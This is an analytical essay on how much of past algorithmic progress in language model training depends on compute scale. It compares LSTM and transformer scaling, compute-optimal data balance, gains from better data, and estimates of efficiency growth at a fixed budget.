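*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* looked for the missing gains by experiment. One team trained both old and new designs on the same web text, so differences between developers did not affect the comparison. They began with a small transformer and changed one component at a time, such as the optimizer, the way the network keeps track of word order, or the normalization that keeps its internal numbers in a workable range. For each change, they measured how much computation the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes reduced that computation by less than a factor of 2.

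The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results, including the gain from replacing a recurrent network with a transformer, gives a combined gain of 21.7-fold, but the researchers measured 7.9-fold when they made all the changes together. Estimates that multiply the gains from many small improvements tested separately are therefore likely to be too high.

Some innovations are hard to test at this size, so the paper uses figures from other studies: about 2 for mixtures of experts, up to 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives a total gain of about 76, roughly 1/290 of the 22,000 that the historical record seems to show.

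### An advantage that grows with the budget

The researchers then trained each design at a range of sizes. Their recurrent network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), the standard design for language before 2017. The LSTMs had up to 20.5 million parameters and the transformers up to 29 million. The researchers set the irreducible loss at 1.9 and fitted the rest to the training computation C:

$$L_{\text{transformer}} - 1.9 \propto C^{-0.093}, \qquad L_{\text{LSTM}} - 1.9 \propto C^{-0.067}$$

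To match a transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's budget multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, which it reached with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29 times as efficient at a loss of 4.4.

Later changes to the transformer did not have this effect. Undoing four of the main changes made since 2017 lowered the exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089. Swapping the modern optimizer for an older one also left the exponent about the same.

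The paper identifies one other scale-dependent improvement, a better division of the computing budget between parameters and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra computation into larger models. The Chinchilla work of 2022 showed that parameters and data should grow about equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* takes the Chinchilla formula as correct and calculates how much computation the older advice wasted. By its formula, correcting the balance gains a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for the trend in notable models in 2023.

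At that 2023 budget, the gains since the LSTM multiply as follows.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes, including mixtures of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The reconstructed total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better tokenizers, many small untested ideas or errors in the extrapolation could explain the gap.

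### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest LSTMs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure extends their curve by five orders of magnitude. Over that distance, a small error in the slope becomes very large. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still matched the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would range from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper, which extrapolated to about 10²³ FLOP, estimated the total gain at 6,930.

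The fits are tight, so the larger worry is whether the researchers tuned each design well. Many groups have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but very little has been published on scaling LSTMs. Settings can matter a lot. In the paper's own tests, removing dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, cut one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. If better settings existed for the larger LSTMs, their curve would be steeper and the transformer's advantage would grow more slowly. The sequences were also only 128 tokens long, which may understate the transformer's advantage on longer texts.

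Earlier studies disagree about whether a model's design can change the scaling exponent. A 2021 comparison on speech also found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs, but several others found that new architectures and optimizers left the exponent nearly unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues say that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* shows conclusively that past progress favoured large scales. That seems too strong, because the experiments used models with under 30 million parameters, though the transformer's advantage clearly grows within the tested range. The total of 3,360 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

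### What a fixed machine would have gained

Someone limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP per training run would have gained about 20-fold in efficiency from all the algorithmic progress between 2012 and 2023, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. That is a factor of 1.3 a year, slower than Moore's law, which gives an improvement of about 32-fold in ten years.

A machine large enough for 10²² FLOP would have gained far more, but mostly in one step. If it had existed in 2012, its owners could have replaced their LSTM with a transformer in 2017 and gained a factor of about 350. Everything else in the reconstruction combined gives a factor of less than 10. Even if all of that had come in the following six years, the gain would have been less than a factor of 1.5 a year. A scale-dependent improvement still works on a fixed machine, but its gain stops growing when the compute budget stops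 growing.

This also explains how the data can show steady progress when nobody is discovering anything. Suppose developers train the same design, a modern transformer with a mixture of experts, with more compute each year. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, while its efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2. A researcher who measures progress from an old baseline will count the growth in compute as better software.

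For this reason, Forethought regards scale-dependent improvements as moderate evidence that restrictions on algorithmic progress won't work unless they also limit computation. If computing budgets keep growing, known algorithms become more valuable without any new research.

If efficiency at a fixed scale of computing improves by a factor of about 1.5 a year, the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude that Forethought estimates are left would take about 34 to 91 years, compared with 13 to 34 years at a factor of 3. But someone could still find another change as large as the transformer, and its whole gain would be available immediately on a large fixed machine.

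Scale seems to matter for post-training too. Ho points out that training a model to reason would plausibly have been wasted on one as small as GPT-2. By one estimate, this training improved the first reasoning models as much as ten times more pretraining computation would have, though they also used much more computation per answer. Researchers with only a small machine might not recognise such a method as promising. They can also overrate other methods, since Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small tests and then fail in large ones.

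### Whether researchers would have found other methods

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues express the pessimistic case in a simple model, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training computation:

$$\text{capability} = \min(A,\,T)\times T$$

With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further adds nothing, because the machine can't make use of better algorithms. If AI systems took over research in this situation, they could invent many algorithms without becoming more capable.

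But researchers may have developed methods that suit large budgets because budgets were growing. They had little reason to look for methods that would be useful only at a scale nobody could afford, and no way to test them. If computing power stopped growing, they would presumably try to get more out of a fixed amount, as university laboratories already do. The past rate of progress at a fixed scale would then be too low a forecast of future progress, because few of the best-funded researchers were trying to improve it.

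The NanoGPT speedrun supports this reply, since its contestants have kept finding large gains with fixed hardware and a small model.

Cunningham and colleagues give another figure that would support this if it measured software alone. They write that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But they define algorithmic efficiency by computation, not time, and training time also falls when chips get faster or developers use more of them. They also give no source for the figure and don't say which machines it compares. The analysis of the speedrun that counted FLOP found a gain of only about 30-fold by spring 2026. Unless the 700-fold comparison used the same hardware for both dates, some of the gain comes from better chips and the figure can't show how far software improved.

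### Better data or better algorithms

Some of the measured progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of it does. Developers once trained on web pages with little selection, but now they filter the pages, choose the mixture carefully and add text that other models have written for the tasks they care about. They also pay a great deal for data. Ho notes that Surge AI, a data supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion.

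Better data count as better software, but gains from distillation and model-written text count only in part, because the usual comparisons leave out the computing used by the larger model that produced the text. If that model needed a bigger machine, the gain depended on that machine too.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* trained and tested every model on the same collection of web text, so it could show little about the effect of data. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested that effect in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, for which a trained classifier picked out the most useful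 pages. They trained models on combinations of recipe and collection, using 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a 12.0-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplied together, these would make a 44-fold gain, but the combined improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Patel and Han conclude from the test scores that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, but a combined gain of only a third of the product suggests that they overlap a good deal.

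This is the most useful result for a fixed machine, because it compares old and new software, including data, at the same budget. It starts from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so none of the gain comes from switching from LSTMs to transformers. Progress of 1.57 times a year is well above 1, which would mean no progress, and well below Ho's guess of 10.

The 12-fold gain from data depends heavily on the tests, which reward the kind of clear, factual English prose that modern filters select. Models trained on The Pile, a 2020 collection that added code, patents and scientific papers, scored worse on them than models trained on OpenWebText. A programming test might have reversed that result. Another large comparison, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites, found that most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, though the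 newest collection in the study had a claimed 10-fold gain.

Filtering may also matter less for larger models. A small model has limited capacity, so every useless page displaces something better. Patel and Han suggest that a large model has capacity to spare and may do better with more text of lower average quality, since strict filtering would leave so little that the model would have to read it dozens of times. They also point out that most of the collections are selected from the same web archive, and that the gains from selecting more carefully are limited.

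They think the work on model design was important despite its modest gain. Much of it made large training runs possible by keeping the calculations stable and fitting them into memory. This is another way research helped people with growing computing budgets, and a researcher whose budget stayed at 10¹⁹ FLOP would have had little use for it.

Data probably explain recent progress better than scale does. Ho observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, so scale-dependent improvements could not have contributed much. Beren Millidge saw signs in 2025 that algorithms had begun to contribute more, such as the spread of the Muon optimizer and new reinforcement learning methods. But reinforcement learning also depends on data. It began to work when models had learned enough from text to succeed at some tasks by themselves,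 which gave developers successes to reward.

### What recent models show

Researchers can also hold computation constant statistically. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how a model's score depends on its training computation, release period and developer. They gave each major developer its own term in the formula, which avoids the assumption that Whitfill criticised.

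Between the first and last of the three periods, the improvement that all developers shared was equivalent to 7.5 times more computation. The midpoints of these two periods are about 20 months apart, so the annual gain was about 3.5 times. On a test of competition mathematics, the shared improvement was 11 times.

Differences among developers were larger. Microsoft's models used computation 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's 2.3 times as efficiently. Microsoft makes the Phi models, which were trained largely on text generated by other models, so part of its lead may come from computation done by others. Even within one company, after allowing for release dates, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. With so much variation, the choice of models can easily change an estimate of the average rate.

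The best models improved mainly because they were trained with more computation. Training computation grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, the top scorers in the first and last periods, and Mertens and colleagues find that this growth alone could account for the whole rise in the top score. Better software mattered much more for small models. Among the major developers, the computation needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold.

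This study can't show whether gains depend on scale, because its formula assumes the shared gain is the same for small and large models. Its 7.5-fold figure also includes gains from distillation and any tuning for the test itself, which are probably the main reasons it implies faster progress than Patel and Han measured.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* takes a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate of a factor of 3.2 a year, based on the fall in the price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other half is split equally among the estimates for language models (2.7 a year), image classifiers (2.5) and the part of the gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that doesn't depend on scale (1.09). The average is a factor of 2.5 a year.

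An average is hard to interpret here, because the lowest figure measures something different from the others. The paper calculates the returns to efficiency research by dividing the rate of efficiency progress by the growth in research staff. The average rate gives returns of 1.07, just above the threshold for an acceleration, but the scale-independent rate alone would give about 0.1, which would rule out an acceleration. The paper finds that uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an acceleration would happen.

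The table compares the main measurements of training efficiency.

| Measurement | Period | Total gain | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers at a fixed accuracy | 2012 to 2019 | 44 | 1.7 |
| Language models, fitted to published results | 2012 to 2023 | 22,000 | 2.5 |
| Retrained designs, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 2012 to 2023 | 3,360 | 2.1 |
| Retrained designs at 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2012 to 2023 | 20 | 1.3 |
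| Retrained designs and data at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2019 to 2025 | 15 | 1.6 |
| Recent models, shared gain | 2023 to 2024 | 7.5 | 3.5 |

The two experiments that kept the computing budget small and constant found that algorithmic efficiency grew by factors of 1.3 and 1.6 a year. These are the best available figures for a small fixed budget. They are probably somewhat low for a large one, and they leave out gains from post-training.

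### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The experiments behind the claim of scale dependence were very small. The final runs for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* took three days on eight V100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. Training a single LSTM with 10²¹ FLOP would reduce the extrapolation from five orders of magnitude to about one. One H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed could do that many operations in about 700 hours, though an LSTM would take longer because it processes each text one token at a time.

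For this test, the fitted curves predict that an LSTM trained with 10²¹ FLOP would do only as well as a transformer trained with about 5 × 10¹⁸, a roughly 200-fold advantage for the transformer. If the advantage had stopped growing at the 29-fold measured in the small runs, the transformer would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Researchers would have to tune the LSTM carefully at each size, since poor tuning would produce the same result as a real difference in slope.

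To separate the effects of data and algorithms, researchers would also need to repeat Patel and Han's grid of recipes and text collections at budgets up to about 10²² FLOP, with tests of programming and mathematics as well as general knowledge. If the 12-fold gain from better data shrank towards 1 as the budget grew, small experiments would be overstating the importance of data. If the gain held steady, better data would be a source of progress that doesn't require more computing power.

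The same grid could test the reply that researchers found large-scale methods because they were looking for them, provided it included recipes developed for small compute budgets, such as those from the speedrun. If these beat the standard recipes by a wide margin at 10¹⁸ FLOP but lost their lead at 10²², that would indicate that researchers can tailor methods to the scale they have. Progress on a fixed machine could then be faster than the historical record suggests.
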